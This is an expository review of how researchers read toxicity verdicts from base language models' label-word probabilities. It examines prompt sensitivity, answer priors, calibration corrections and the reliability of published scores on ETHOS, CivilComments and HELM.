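# Prompt sensitivity and calibration in measuring base models' toxicity judgments

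## How a toxicity verdict is read from a base model

Toxicity detection is the task of deciding whether a piece of text, usually an online comment, is abusive or otherwise harmful. For years the usual tool was a classifier trained on thousands of comments with human labels. With a large language model, a researcher can skip the labels by putting a comment into a prompt and asking in ordinary English whether it is toxic. Researchers have also tried this with base models, which are language models trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. A good result with a base model would suggest that text prediction alone teaches a model to tell toxic comments from harmless ones.

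Researchers have to compute a base model's toxicity verdict from probabilities, because the model doesn't give an answer in the ordinary sense. They choose how to word the question, which words stand for each answer, whether to put solved examples before the question, and what threshold separates toxic from not toxic. Any of these choices can change the measured accuracy. Prompt sensitivity is the variation in accuracy caused by the prompt.

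### A model that only continues text

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It returns, for each token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, write this probability as P(xₙ | x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). GPT-3, the 2020 base model used in much of the early work, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so its output is a list of about 50,000 probabilities that sum to one, none of which is a toxicity rating.

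Chat assistants start out as base models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, lists three stages that produce the base model: pretraining, midtraining and an extension to long texts. Supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning then turn it into a model that follows instructions and normally replies to a question in the prompt. A base model continues the document, so it may follow a question with another question or the next person's comment, as ordinary web text often does.

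This is why evaluators of base models tend to look at probabilities instead of generated text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise says that scoring by probability is more common when evaluating pretraining, because models at that stage lack a question-and-answer format. The method suits models whose weights are public because, as Biderman and colleagues note, many companies that sell access to a model do not reveal its probabilities.

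### From probabilities to a verdict

The researcher starts from a prompt template, a fixed wording with a gap for the comment. A typical one puts the comment in quotation marks, asks on the next line "Does the above text contain rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language?" and ends with the word "Answer:", so that an answer ought to come next. The researcher also picks two label words, one for each class, most often "Yes" and "No". The model processes the filled-in prompt once. The researcher then looks up the probabilities of the two label words, ignores the rest of the list, and computes the toxicity score as the share of "Yes" in their sum:

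$$p = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) made this formula common for toxicity in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*. *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference* (2022) used it as a baseline, and the evaluation of an instruction-tuned model in *Aya Model* (2024) also normalises the likelihoods of "yes" and "no". Finally, a comment counts as toxic if p is at or above a threshold, which is 0.5 by default.

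Suppose the comment is "Whoever wrote this should go back to school", and a base model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.03 and "No" a probability of 0.05. Then p = 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.05) = 0.375, which is below 0.5, so the verdict is "not toxic". But the two label words account for only 8% of the probability. The remaining 92% is on other tokens, perhaps a line break, "It", "Absolutely", or "yes" in lower case, some of which would have begun an answer. The formula ignores this 92%, so label probabilities of 0.375 and 0.625 would give the same score, as would 0.0003 and 0.0005.

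Real base models also put little probability on the answer words. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether negated geographic statements were true and read the answer from the words "True" and "False". Two Gemma 3 base models put only 18% and 25% of their probability on the two words combined. As a safeguard, he excluded conditions below 30% from his statistical comparisons. The worked example above, at 8%, would have been excluded too, but its score of 0.375 doesn't show this.

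Evaluators fix two label words in advance to avoid what Biderman and colleagues call the "Key Problem" of evaluation: one answer can be worded in many ways, and no simple program recognises them all as the same. Fixing the labels still leaves small technical decisions. "Yes" with a space in front is a different token from "Yes" without one, and Laubrock added the probabilities of the spellings together. A label such as "non-toxic" may take several tokens, and its log-probability is then the sum of theirs. This tends to give longer labels lower scores, so some evaluators divide by length to compensate.

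Many papers report the log-odds, log(P(Yes)/P(No)), instead of p. In the example this is log(0.6), or about −0.51. Either value can be computed from the other, and a score of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of zero.

### Where the reference labels come from

To check whether a verdict is right, a researcher needs labels, which can come from crowd annotators. Commonly, several people judge each comment, and its label is the fraction who call it toxic. *Beyond Toxic* (2023) describes a training set of this kind in which 92% of the comments have a label below 0.5. Researchers who use such a set have to convert the fractions to a yes or no, usually with a cutoff of 0.5. Instructions to annotators vary a good deal. For a dataset from the company Surge AI, for example, annotators had to pick out comments they personally found toxic, without a strict definition.

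The other main source is Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1 for any short text. Schick and colleagues used it to label their texts, counting a text as positive when its score was above 0.5. Using a program as the reference is cheap, but "accuracy" then means agreement with another classifier rather than with people. Schick and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.65 between Perspective's toxicity scores and human annotations on a small sample of texts. At that level of correlation, a base model can disagree with Perspective about a comment and still match what most readers would say.

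Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and found problems with its labels and versioning. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to drive people out of the discussion. The instructions to annotators treated either part as sufficient, so the labels do not correspond to the definition. Jigsaw also retrained the system without version numbers. When other researchers rescored *RealToxicityPrompts*, a widely used collection of text snippets, with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number of toxic prompts. The same base model, given the same prompt, would get a different accuracy against each set of labels. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition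 Period*, the service will end after December 31, 2026, so researchers will no longer be able to repeat such a check.

The word "toxic" is a problem because datasets that look interchangeable often label different things. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) treats offensive language as the broadest category. Abusive language is offensive language with a strong element of intent, and hate speech, which attacks people over a group identity, falls under both. Dataset makers do not follow any such scheme. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) describes one dataset that reserves "hate speech" for threats and incitement and labels insults and humiliation "offensive", alongside others that call all of it hate speech. *Define Your Terms* (2024) includes a definition that counts a post as offensive if it could offend anyone.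 *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) reproduces the MuTox dataset's definition, which includes profanity and pornographic language. A cheerful message containing a swear word could be toxic under that definition but not under Perspective's.

The share of text counted as toxic can depend greatly on how "toxic" is defined. *Beyond Toxic* reports that in a well-known set of tweets from 2017, 77.4% are labelled "offensive language", 5.8% "hate speech" and 16.8% neither. The toxic share is therefore 83.2% if "toxic" means offensive or hateful, but 5.8% if it means only hateful.

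### How evaluators score the verdicts

Comparing verdicts with labels gives four counts: true positives (toxic comments the method catches), false positives (harmless comments it flags), false negatives (toxic comments it misses) and true negatives. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, define the usual measures from these. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. Precision is the share of flagged comments that really are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic comments that the method flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as

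$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where TP, FP and FN are the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives. F1 looks at one class only, here the toxic one. Macro-F1 computes it for each class separately and takes the average, so that failure on the non-toxic class also costs something.

All of these need a threshold, but AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random non-toxic one, with ties counting as one half. An AUC of 1 means perfect ordering, 0.5 means no ordering, and below 0.5 means non-toxic comments tend to score higher than toxic ones.

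A useful baseline for any reported score is a method that ignores the comment and always answers "Yes". On a test set that is half toxic, this method has an accuracy of 0.5, a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.667. If it also gives every comment the same score, its AUC is 0.5. When a share b of the comments is toxic, its accuracy is b and its F1 is 2b/(1+b). Its F1 on the non-toxic class is 0, so its macro-F1 is b/(1+b).

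| Test set | Share toxic | Accuracy | F1 | Macro-F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50% | 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| Crowd-labelled training set, cut at one half | 8% | 0.08 | 0.148 | 0.074 | 0.5 |
| 2017 tweets, offensive or hateful | 83.2% | 0.83 | 0.908 | 0.454 | 0.5 |
| 2017 tweets, hateful only | 5.8% | 0.06 | 0.110 | 0.055 | 0.5 |

An F1 of 0.67 on a balanced set is therefore no evidence that a model can recognize toxicity, and on the tweets even 0.9 may not be. Lipton and colleagues prove that if a classifier has no information about the texts, its expected F1 rises with the number of texts it calls positive, so its best policy is to call all of them positive. *The Dutch Draw* (2022) extends the idea to other measures and finds that for many of them the best strategy that ignores the input is to predict the same class every time.

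The same check guards against the opposite mistake of dismissing a model that can tell toxic comments from harmless ones. A base model may answer "Yes" to every comment because all its scores lie above 0.5, even though it scores the toxic comments higher than the harmless ones. Its accuracy on a balanced set is then 0.5, the same as for the blind method, but its AUC can be close to 1. Near-constant answers are common enough to make this a practical concern. Laubrock had base and post-trained models judge whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and in 23 of 36 conditions a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

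### Two meanings of calibration

"Calibration" has two senses in this literature. In the first, less ambiguously called statistical calibration, probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70% of comments scored 0.7 are toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective's scores are not calibrated in this sense because Jigsaw normalised them against an artificial dataset that was half toxic.

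The second sense of "calibration" comes from *Calibrate Before Use* by Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), who worked with GPT-3 and GPT-2. A prompt may favour one label word whatever text it contains, and calibrating means estimating and removing that preference, as one zeroes a scale. In a footnote, they distinguish this goal from the statistical one. With one of their sentiment prompts, GPT-3 classified far too many inputs as positive at the usual threshold of 0.5, but a threshold of 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy. From here on, "calibration" without an adjective has this sense.

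Neither property guarantees the other. A score can still be far too confident after the preference is removed. A method that scores every comment 0.08, on a set where 8% are toxic, has perfect statistical calibration, but its scores can't be used to tell any two comments apart.

### Knowledge or artifact

If a new wording of the question adds 0.6 to the log-odds of every comment, the earlier comment with log-odds of −0.51 rises to 0.09, its score goes from 0.375 to 0.52, and its verdict changes to "toxic". The order of the comments and the AUC stay the same, so it would be odd to say that the model now knows more or less about toxicity. Laubrock describes this distinction with two terms from psychology. Sensitivity is how well the scores separate the classes, and the criterion is how readily a judge gives one answer over the other. He concludes that the criterion is a property of the model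 and the prompt together. For the OLMo 2 base model, swapping the order in which the question named the two options reduced the share of "AI" answers on one set of short messages from 89% to 0%.

Sensitivity also depends on the prompt. In the same experiments, it shifted somewhat with the order of the options, and rewording the question considerably changed some of the comparisons between base and post-trained models. A reordering of this kind is harder to interpret than a common shift, because it could mean that the model draws the distinction poorly or that one of the prompts measures it poorly. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Flaw or Artifact?*, using instruction-tuned models and general question-answering tests. Across 12 templates, Gemma 2's accuracy on one science test ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 when they scored answers by probability. When another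 model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell from 0.28 to 0.005. Their warning about scoring by probability also applies to base models, but their remedy is harder to use there because base models often write no answer to judge.

Some sensitivity to the prompt is desirable, since a prompt that asks about hate speech should produce different verdicts from one that asks about rudeness. A model with stable knowledge of toxicity would rank comments in an order that agrees with human labels well above chance, and the ranking would hold under changes that keep the question's meaning, such as a paraphrase, another pair of label words or different examples in the prompt. Accuracy that appears under one wording or threshold and disappears under similar ones looks more like an artifact. How much of the toxicity recognition that researchers have reported for base models reflects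 stable knowledge, and how much is an artifact?

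## Published scores on toxicity and hate-speech test sets

Most of the evidence that base models recognise toxicity comes from tests that AI developers and academics published between 2021 and 2023. Nearly all of these tests used one of two collections of online comments, ETHOS or CivilComments. The scores range from chance level to an F1 above 0.8, and OPT-175B scored at both extremes.

### GPT-3 on ETHOS

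*Detecting Hate Speech with GPT-3* (Chiu, Collins and Alexander, 2021) was an early test of Davinci, the largest GPT-3 base model, on ETHOS, a set of 998 YouTube and Reddit comments with crowd labels for hate speech. The zero-shot prompt was "Is the following text sexist? Answer yes or no.", followed by the comment and "Answer:". A second version was about racism. The researchers sampled replies with a little randomness, 100 times per question, and did not look at the model's probabilities.

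Each version of the question had 30 hateful and 30 neutral comments, so the test sets were balanced. The published counts confirm this, with 2,984 usable answers about racist comments against 2,983 about neutral ones, and 2,927 about sexist comments against 2,995 about neutral ones. The total is 111 short of 12,000 because the researchers dropped replies that were neither yes nor no. Of these, 73 were about sexist comments, and counting them as misses would lower the recall for sexism only from 79% to 77%.

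GPT-3's accuracy was 58% for racism and 55% for sexism, where guessing gives 50%. Its recall for sexism was 79%, but it also answered "Yes" to 69% of the neutral comments, so most of that recall reflects a tendency to answer "Yes" regardless of the comment. Asking 100 times gives a good estimate of how the model answers these 60 comments, but its accuracy on another 60 could easily differ by six points.

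The overall F1 scores in the paper are 70% for zero-shot prompts, 55% with one demonstration and 62% with three, which would mean that demonstrations made the model worse. The zero-shot score can't be right, because zero-shot F1 was 58% for racism and 63% for sexism, and the F1 of the two sets together has to lie between those values. The paper's counts give overall F1 scores of 61%, 57% and 68%, which agree much better with the accuracies of 56%, 55% and 67%.

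Always answering "Yes" would give an F1 of 66.7% on these balanced sets. GPT-3's F1 is below that zero-shot and barely above it with three demonstrations, even though its accuracy with three demonstrations was 17 points better than guessing.

Chiu and colleagues got their best results from a different prompt, which showed the model one sexist, one racist and one neutral comment and asked it to choose among the three labels. Accuracy rose to 83% for racism and 85% for sexism. These test sets had two neutral comments for every hateful one, so always answering "neither" would be 67% accurate. The scoring was lenient, since a neutral comment that the model called "racist" still counted as correct in the sexism results. When only exact matches are counted, the model was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for always answering "neither".

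That is still an improvement over a blind method, and it is the best evidence in the paper that GPT-3 could recognise hateful comments. But its performance was not very stable, with the F1 for racism ranging from 69% to 87% across ten sets of demonstrations. The model also produced 143 different answers, including "vegan" and "I'm a robot". Adding a sentence that listed the three permitted labels almost eliminated the stray answers and raised exact matches to 71%, but it cut the recall for sexist comments from 79% to 50%. Spelling had a smaller effect. Misspelling or censoring offensive words in 61 hateful comments changed the zero-shot verdict for six of them, in two cases from "not racist" to "racist".

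### OPT-175B and GLM-130B on the same comments

Two later reports reused this test to compare large models. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) introduced OPT-175B, Meta's open counterpart to GPT-3, and tested both models. In *GLM-130B*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) added their own Chinese-English model and copied the other two models' scores from the OPT report. All scores are F1.

| Setting | GPT-3 Davinci | OPT-175B | GLM-130B | Always "Yes" |
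|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | .628 | .667 | .688 | .667 |
| One-shot | .616 | .713 | .791 | .667 |
| Few-shot, yes or no | .354 | .759 | .797 | .667 |
| Few-shot, three classes | .672 | .812 | .858 | does not apply |

The last column assumes that both teams kept the balanced sets of Chiu and colleagues. It does not apply to the bottom row, where Zeng and colleagues report micro-F1. Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all classes and equals accuracy when each comment gets exactly one label. Always answering "neither" would give a micro-F1 of .5 on the original mix of comments.

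About 5% of GLM-130B's training tokens came from datasets with instructions, so it is not a pure base model, and Zeng and colleagues think this may have helped it on the test. They also changed the few-shot prompts, rewriting the yes-or-no version to match the one-shot wording and adding the word "Classification" before the colon in the three-class version. The two bottom rows therefore compare different prompts as well as different models, and GLM-130B's lead of about four points over OPT-175B in those rows could come from either.

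OPT-175B's zero-shot F1 of .667 is exactly what a program that always answers "Yes" would get, but this doesn't prove that OPT-175B always did. On a balanced set, a model can get this F1 with any accuracy from 50%, if it flags every comment, to 75%, if it flags half of the hateful comments and nothing else. Zhang and colleagues don't report the counts needed to tell where OPT-175B falls in that range. The whole zero-shot row is compatible with little or no recognition of hate speech. GLM-130B's .688 doesn't change that, because it is too close to the baseline for a test with so few comments.

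The higher scores show that OPT-175B could separate hateful comments from neutral ones to some degree once it had demonstrations. On a balanced set, an F1 of .713 requires an accuracy of at least 60%, and .759 requires at least 68%. No constant answer can produce either score.

GPT-3's F1 of .354 is the strangest number in the table. Zhang and colleagues offer two possible reasons why OPT-175B did so much better: OpenAI's interface may have added safety controls to the original GPT-3, and OPT's training data contained a lot of unmoderated social-media discussion. But a low F1 doesn't necessarily mean that a model recognizes hate speech poorly. Answering "Yes" to a random 27% of the comments would score .354, but so would a model with 61% accuracy that caught 21% of the hateful comments and never flagged a neutral one.

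The second guess is also hard to reconcile with the earlier result. The counts from Chiu and colleagues give Davinci an F1 of .68 with three demonstrations, almost twice as high. A lack of social-media text in GPT-3's training data can't explain why two teams got such different scores from what was nominally the same model. Differences in the prompt, the interface or how the teams extracted the answers are more likely explanations. If so, much of the gap between .354 and .759 does not reflect how well either model can recognise hate speech.

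### Gopher's ranking of CivilComments

*Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on DeepMind's base model Gopher, has better evidence because it reports AUC, which a general preference for "yes" or "no" can't inflate. Its test was also much larger, with 10,000 comments from CivilComments, a public dataset with crowdsourced toxicity labels.

The researchers prompted the models with the question "Does the above text contain rude, hateful, aggressive, disrespectful or unreasonable language?" and computed the toxicity score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They drew the demonstrations at random, half toxic and half not. They did not optimise the wording or the examples, so the result is not the best of many attempts. With 20 demonstrations, the largest model (280 billion parameters) reached an AUC of about 0.76.

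If the scores of toxic and harmless comments follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, an AUC of 0.76 means that their means are about one standard deviation apart, and the best threshold would classify only about 69% of a balanced set correctly. The report describes the result as well below that of classifiers trained for the task, and cites an AUC of 0.97 for Perspective API on Jigsaw's own evaluation. Gopher clearly had some ability to rank comments by toxicity, but not enough to moderate them well.

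The smaller models in the same family, from 44 million to 7.1 billion parameters, did about as well as random guessing or worse. These scores don't establish that knowledge of toxicity appears only in very large models, because a small model could also fail if it can't use a long prompt with 20 solved examples. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, demonstrations consistently helped only the 280-billion-parameter model.

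Another experiment in *Scaling Language Models* supports this explanation. When the models continued pieces of web text, larger models followed toxic openings with more toxic continuations, but this effect levelled off at around 7.1 billion parameters. The 7.1-billion-parameter model responded to toxicity in its input about as strongly as the largest model, yet it was far worse at answering a question about it. Matching a text's tone is easier than judging it, so this doesn't prove that the smaller model had the same knowledge, but it suggests that an AUC near 0.5 can understate what a small model has learned.

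The researchers also examined Gopher's errors on 10,000 comments labeled with the groups they mention. For each group, they compared harmless comments that mention it with toxic comments from the rest of the data, then toxic comments that mention it with harmless comments from the rest. The first comparison gave a low AUC for Muslims because harmless comments about them tended to score too high. The second gave a low AUC for atheists because toxic comments about them tended to score too low.

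Part of Gopher's ranking therefore depended on who a comment was about. Some of this dependence could raise the overall AUC if comments that mention a group are toxic more often than others, but a model that understands toxicity shouldn't rank comments this way. Chiu and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-3. With two of their ten sets of demonstrations, the model called a comment urging transgender people to protect each other "transphobic".

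### HELM's results near chance

Other large base models did much worse on CivilComments in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a comparison of 30 models usually called HELM. OPT-175B had an accuracy of 50.2%, and GPT-3 Davinci had at most 53.2%. The only base models above 60% were BLOOM (around 61%) and TNLG v2 (around 60%). The best model, at 66.8%, was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions.

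In the same evaluation, OPT-175B and several other base models were about 95% accurate at classifying film reviews as positive or negative, so the weak toxicity results do not come from a general inability to classify text from demonstrations. Either toxicity is much harder for these models to classify, or there was a problem with this particular prompt.

The raw answers help to decide between the two. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) reuses HELM's records for 56 base and tuned models on 2,000 comments that mention Black or White people. The prompt asked "Is the passage above toxic?", with "True" and "False" as the possible answers. Only 29.4% of these comments were toxic, so always answering "False" would be 70.6% accurate. The table gives simple accuracies for some of the base models.

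| Method or base model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always "True" | 29.4% |
| OPT-66B | 29.5% |
| OPT-175B | 30.9% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 31.2% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 34.9% |
| TNLG v2 (530B) | 48.7% |
| BLOOM (176B) | 61.8% |
| LLaMA 7B, 13B, 30B, 65B | 43.8%, 43.0%, 71.2%, 55.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, 13B, 70B | 72.0%, 47.9%, 51.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, 12B | 46.5%, 62.9% |
| Falcon 7B, 40B | 70.2%, 65.8% |
| Always "False" | 70.6% |

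OPT-175B scores 30.9% here and 50.2% in the original report. The two figures are consistent if HELM gave the toxic and harmless comments equal weight in its average. A model that always answers "True" scores 50% with that weighting and 29.4% when every comment counts equally. In that case, OPT-175B must have called almost every comment toxic.

The same assumption gives rough estimates for the two better base models. TNLG v2 flagged nearly nine in ten toxic comments and about two-thirds of the harmless ones. BLOOM flagged about six in ten toxic comments and fewer than four in ten harmless ones. The two models distinguished toxic from harmless comments about equally well, but their simple accuracies differ by 13 points because TNLG v2 answered "True" much more often.

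If the models differ mostly in which answer they prefer, that would also explain why size has so little to do with the results. The best Llama 2 model is the smallest, and LLaMA 30B beats LLaMA 65B by almost 16 points, though it would be strange if the larger models knew less about toxicity. Only six of the 56 models beat the constant answer "False", and the best of them was only 1.6 points ahead. Instruction tuning did not solve the problem, since text-davinci-003 scored 65.5%.

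Even a model with Gopher's AUC of 0.76 would score 50% on HELM's measure if all its scores fell on the "True" side of the threshold. HELM used different models, a different question and different label words, so its results neither confirm nor contradict the Gopher result. OPT-175B's F1 of .759 on ETHOS is likewise compatible with its near-constant answers on CivilComments, but neither result alone measures its general ability to detect toxicity.

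HELM contains two more signs that the verdicts were unreliable. First, the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, was at least 0.40 for every model. For a model that is right half the time, that means a confidence of around 90%. Second, accuracy fell when the evaluators altered the comments slightly, for example with typing errors, and counted a comment as correct only if the model got its altered versions right too. TNLG v2 fell from 60.1% to 40.9%. OPT-175B fell from 51.3% to 8.8% on comments that mention Black people and from 50.8% to 24.3% on comments that mention White people. If OPT-175B had given the same answer every time, its accuracy would not have fallen, so its preference for "True" must have been weak enough for small changes to the text to overturn it.

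### LLaMA and its tuned versions

Instruction tuning should help a lot if the main obstacle is that base models handle the question badly. *Can Instruction Fine-Tuned Language Models Identify Social Bias through Prompting?* (Dige, Tian and colleagues, 2023) compared the base model LLaMA with Alpaca and Koala, which other researchers had made by fine-tuning LLaMA on instructions and conversations. Each model had to classify an assistant's answer as biased or unbiased.

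The researchers built a balanced test from BBQ, a set of short stories with questions about social groups. Half of the cases counted as biased because the assistant named one of the people even though the story did not contain the information needed to answer. In the other half, the story supported the answer. In one biased case, the story describes a bad relationship between a man and a woman, and the assistant answers that the man is the abusive one. To label this correctly, a model has to detect that the story does not include this information. The test therefore partly measures reading comprehension, and its results apply only loosely to toxicity.

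Alpaca 7B reached 56.7% accuracy, the best result in the study, with a prompt that listed the kinds of bias and asked for reasons. With the same prompt, both sizes of LLaMA called nearly every answer biased, which gives about 50% accuracy on a balanced set. Alpaca 7B did no better than guessing with six of the other seven prompts. Koala 7B did worse than LLaMA 7B on most prompts despite its tuning.

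Dige and colleagues attribute LLaMA's failure to a poor grasp of the instruction. The results fit that explanation, but they can't show whether LLaMA had any relevant knowledge, because the researchers classified the text each model wrote without looking at probabilities. The comparison is also flawed because the tuned models got their usual instruction format, while LLaMA got the bare question. Still, tuning improved accuracy by only a few points at best, so misunderstanding the question was probably not the only problem.

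### Newer scores

There are few published toxicity scores for open base models from 2025 or 2026. The 2026 table based on HELM's records covers only models from 2023 or earlier. Recent papers on toxicity detection mostly test instruction-tuned models, which are what a moderator would use.

*Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (2025) reports that the tuned model GPT-4o-mini was 75.37% accurate on a set of comments from Jigsaw and 94.37% on a set of hate-speech examples. Two older methods that learn from eight examples scored 61% and 63% on the first set, and 87% and 89% on the second. Since every method did much better on the hate-speech set, a score of 94% there is weaker evidence of the model's ability than it seems.

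*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) covers 766 human-labelled posts about AI, of which 14.6% were toxic. Always answering "not toxic" would have been 85.4% accurate, so the researchers relied on F1 for the toxic class and on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is zero for a constant answer. GPT-5.4-mini, also a tuned model, reached a kappa of 0.72. This shows that a current language model can agree well with human judgments of toxicity, but it doesn't show how much of that ability the model had before tuning. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same posts to the base and tuned versions of an open model and comparing their AUCs.

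## How answer priors and competing wordings distort the score

HELM's results don't show whether OPT-175B fails to distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones or distinguishes them but answers "True" to almost all of them. To find out, a researcher has to separate the comment's effect on the score from that of the answer prior, the model's preference for one label word whatever text it is judging. The score is also distorted because a model can word the same answer in several ways, and the formula for the toxicity score counts only one of them.

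### The log-odds as a sum

For a comment x, one can write the log-odds of the two label words as

$$\log\frac{P(\text{Yes}\mid x)}{P(\text{No}\mid x)} = s(x) + b$$

The toxicity score is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s(x)−b)), where s(x) depends on the comment and b is the answer prior, which depends on the model, the prompt and the label words. At the usual threshold of 0.5, a comment counts as toxic if s(x) is at least −b, so raising b has the same effect as lowering the threshold.

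*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) derives such a split from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{Yes}\mid x)}{P(\text{No}\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid \text{Yes})}{P(x\mid \text{No})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})}$$

The fraction containing x compares the comment's probability given "Yes" with its probability given "No", and its logarithm is s(x). The last fraction compares the probabilities of the two answers before the model has seen any comment, and its logarithm is b.

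The split is always possible for a single prompt, because b can be any constant. Across two prompts, it holds only if switching from one to the other changes the log-odds of every comment by the same amount.

Suppose the claim is true and a test set contains five toxic comments, with s(x) values of 2.0, 1.4, 0.9, 0.6 and −0.3, and five harmless ones, with values of 0.4, −0.2, −0.7, −1.1 and −1.8. The table gives the results for six prompts that differ only in b.

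| b | Comments flagged | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.92 |
| −1.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.333 | 0.92 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.889 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.70 | 0.769 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.92 |

The AUC is 0.92 in every row because the toxic comment scores higher in 23 of the 25 possible toxic-harmless pairs. Adding the same b to both scores can't change which is higher, and p always rises with the log-odds. Accuracy and F1 range from useless to good across the same rows.

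Real prompts can behave much like this, as experiments on other tasks show. *Generative Calibration* tested GPT2-XL, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Each prompt contained four demonstrations, in different mixtures and orders. The average AUC was typically above 0.95 and changed little across prompts, while the average F1 hardly reached 0.8 and varied much more. The demonstrations seem to have mainly affected b.

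The effect can be very large. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, asked base and instruction-tuned models yes-or-no questions about very short stories, where half the correct answers were yes and half were no. The 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 was 59.0% accurate, and their measure of bias implies that it gave the same answer to 91% of the questions. They then subtracted each answer's average log-probability over 100 held-out questions from its log-probability on each test question, which shifts every log-odds by the same constant. This raised the base version's accuracy to 87.9%, but the tuned version's only from 86.6% to 88.7%, so the gap between them shrank from almost 28 points to less than one.

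That was the most extreme of their four yes-or-no datasets. On the other three, the same correction raised the base model's score by 7 to 12 points. None of these experiments used toxic comments, and Gopher's AUC of 0.76 on CivilComments suggests that s(x) separates the classes much less cleanly for toxicity than for film reviews. Removing the prior would still reveal whatever separation exists.

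### Measuring the prior with a neutral text

One way to estimate b is to put a neutral text into the prompt in place of the comment and look up the two probabilities again. The earlier example had 0.03 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "No", and so a score of 0.375. Suppose that with a neutral text, the same prompt gives "Yes" 0.01 and "No" 0.04. The model then leans towards "No" even when there is nothing to judge. Dividing each probability by its neutral counterpart gives 0.03/0.01 = 3 for "Yes" and 0.05/0.04 = 1.25 for "No", so the corrected score is

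$$\frac{3}{3 + 1.25} \approx 0.71$$

and the verdict changes to "toxic". In log-odds, b is log(0.01/0.04), or about −1.39. Subtracting it from the comment's −0.51 leaves s(x) at about 0.88.

This result depends on the choice of neutral text. If another text gave 0.02 and 0.03, the corrected values would be 1.5 and 1.67, the score would be 0.47 and the verdict would remain "not toxic". However, no text is guaranteed to be neutral. *Generative Calibration* raises this objection to "N/A", the dummy input in Zhao and colleagues' version of the correction. A model might associate "N/A" with one of the answers, and such strings rarely appear in this position in training data. *Generative Calibration* instead averages the label probabilities over 100 texts that the model generated in the style of the demonstrations.

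Word frequency is not a reliable way to predict b without measuring it, although Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favours answers that are common in its training data. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) tested 20 pairs of label words on five base and tuned models with eight or nine billion parameters. Three of these were diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In 14 cases, a model gave nearly all its answers to one word of a pair in which one word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other. The more common word was favoured in seven of these cases, no better than chance. The model's preference without any demonstrations was a better predictor, matching the direction in 33 of 45 cases.

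The prior also differs between models of the same family. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) had four sizes of GPT-3 choose between "yes" and "no" after only the word "answer:", with no question. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, two sizes scored 62.2% accuracy and the other two scored 37.8%. These figures add up to 100%, so each pair preferred a different word.

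Bhatt and Ivanova tested whether a correction estimated in one setting works in another. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the gain in accuracy and the reduction in bias. Only 10% of transfers to another prompt succeeded, along with 10% to another model and 22% to another dataset. A researcher comparing five toxicity prompts therefore needs to estimate b separately for each one.

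The problem persists in newer and larger models. The models in *RBCorr* leaned moderately towards "No" on yes-or-no questions, though the larger and the tuned versions usually leaned less. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) tested ten models on 279 classification tasks and found that substantial preferences for certain answers remained after instruction tuning, with demonstrations in the prompt, and even after calibration.

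### When the prior changes with the comment

The AUC argument fails if b varies between comments. Suppose that, in the invented test set, the harmless comments with values of −0.2 and −0.7 mention a religious group, and that a new prompt adds 1.5 to the log-odds of any comment that does. Their values rise to 1.3 and 0.8, above those of some toxic comments, and the AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.76. No single correction to b can fix this, because the amount to subtract depends on the comment. Such a shift could explain the low AUC that *Scaling Language Models* reported for harmless comments about Muslims.

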